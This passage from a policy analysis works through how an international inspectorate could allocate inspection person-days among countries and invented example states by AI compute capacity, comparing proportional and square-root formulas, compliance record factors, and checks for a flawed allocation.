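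Estimates for single sites also change quickly. Epoch's analysts track Horinger in satellite images, looking for steam, blurred fan blades on the cooling towers and parked cars. They estimate its computing capacity at 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August 2026. At one person-day for every 4,000 H100-equivalents, an inspectorate that set its schedule in January 2026 would have given the site five person-days, but by August it would have needed twenty. If only sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents counted, Horinger would bring China no inspections until a new building opens, which Epoch expects in late December 2026.

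Another Epoch AI table lists Colossus 2 at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, a third more than the figure above. Horinger would then have 5.5% of Colossus 2's capacity instead of 7%. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a measure based on that record could be badly wrong before the next yearly review.

A count of all chips is steadier but still needs frequent updates. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the five invented states all doubled their stocks and the inspectorate hired no more inspectors, the percentages in the allocation table would stay the same, but the chance of catching ten misused racks under the proportional split would fall from 90% to 66% in every state.

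### Which choice matters most

The next table starts from the proportional split among real countries and changes one choice at a time.

| Choice | United States | China | All other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 7,200 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| Measure: known clusters, May 2025 | 7,500 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Measure: number of chips | No figure | 1,800 | No figure |
| Measure: number of sites among the 60 largest | No figure | 500 | No figure |
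| Formula: square root, with the others as one state | 5,340 | 1,990 | 2,670 |
| Formula: square root, with nine equal others | 3,481 | 1,297 | 5,222 |
| Record factors from 0.8 to 1.3, rescaled | 6,128–8,069 | 640–1,529 | 1,190–2,629 |

*Person-days out of 10,000, calculated from the shares that Epoch AI, 何 and Liang give.*

The shape of the formula matters more than any other choice for the United States and for the states other than China. The United States could lose 3,719 days under the square root but at most 1,072 through record factors. For China, the measure of capacity matters most, because its share ranges from 5% of the largest sites to 18% of the chips by number. Many of China's chips are slower models, so it has a larger share of chips than of computing power. Measuring capacity by the training of notable models would change the last column most. A chart by the commentator Dror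 Poleg, drawn from Epoch's data, shows the United States and China with nearly all the estimated training compute for frontier models, so the other states' 1,800 days would fall almost to zero.

Record factors come second or third in every column. The pattern is similar for the invented states, where the square root moves 2,053 days and the record factors move 1,022. Even if A had the best possible record and everyone else the worst, factors between 0.7 and 1.5 would move only 1,882 days. B is an exception because its 20% share is close to the point where the two formulas agree. It gains 279 days from the square root and 826 from its record. A state with a middling share may therefore care more about its record than about the formula, but negotiators should still give more attention to whether to use the square root than to compliance scores.

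### Recognizing a bad allocation

A reviewer could start by looking for states whose inspection days changed even though their chips and record did not. This check would immediately reveal D's extra 70 days. A change like this may be justified, for example by a cut in the whole inspectorate's budget, but if another state's record caused it, the formula is at fault.

The next check is to divide each state's inspection days by its chips. With factors between 0.8 and 1.3, the state with the most days per chip should get at most about 1.6 times as many as the state with the fewest. Under the square-root formula, E gets 5.5 times as many as A. Unless fixed allowances for small sites or an open investigation explain a ratio that high, it means the formula is affecting the allocation more than the states' conduct is.

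The reviewer should also rerun the calculation with another credible set of chip estimates. If the new estimates raise China's inspection days from 1,000 to 1,500, no one should present the difference between 1,000 and 1,100 as a judgment on its conduct. The reviewer should be equally suspicious of sudden jumps, such as a state's inspection days doubling because one data center has grown from 99,000 chips to 101,000.

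Some faults in an allocation appear only during the year. If the inspectorate planned 2,826 days in B but spent 600 of them disputing access, the plan overstated what inspectors would learn there. If staff keep drawing on the reserve to finish routine visits, there may be nobody left by October to inspect a suspicious warehouse.
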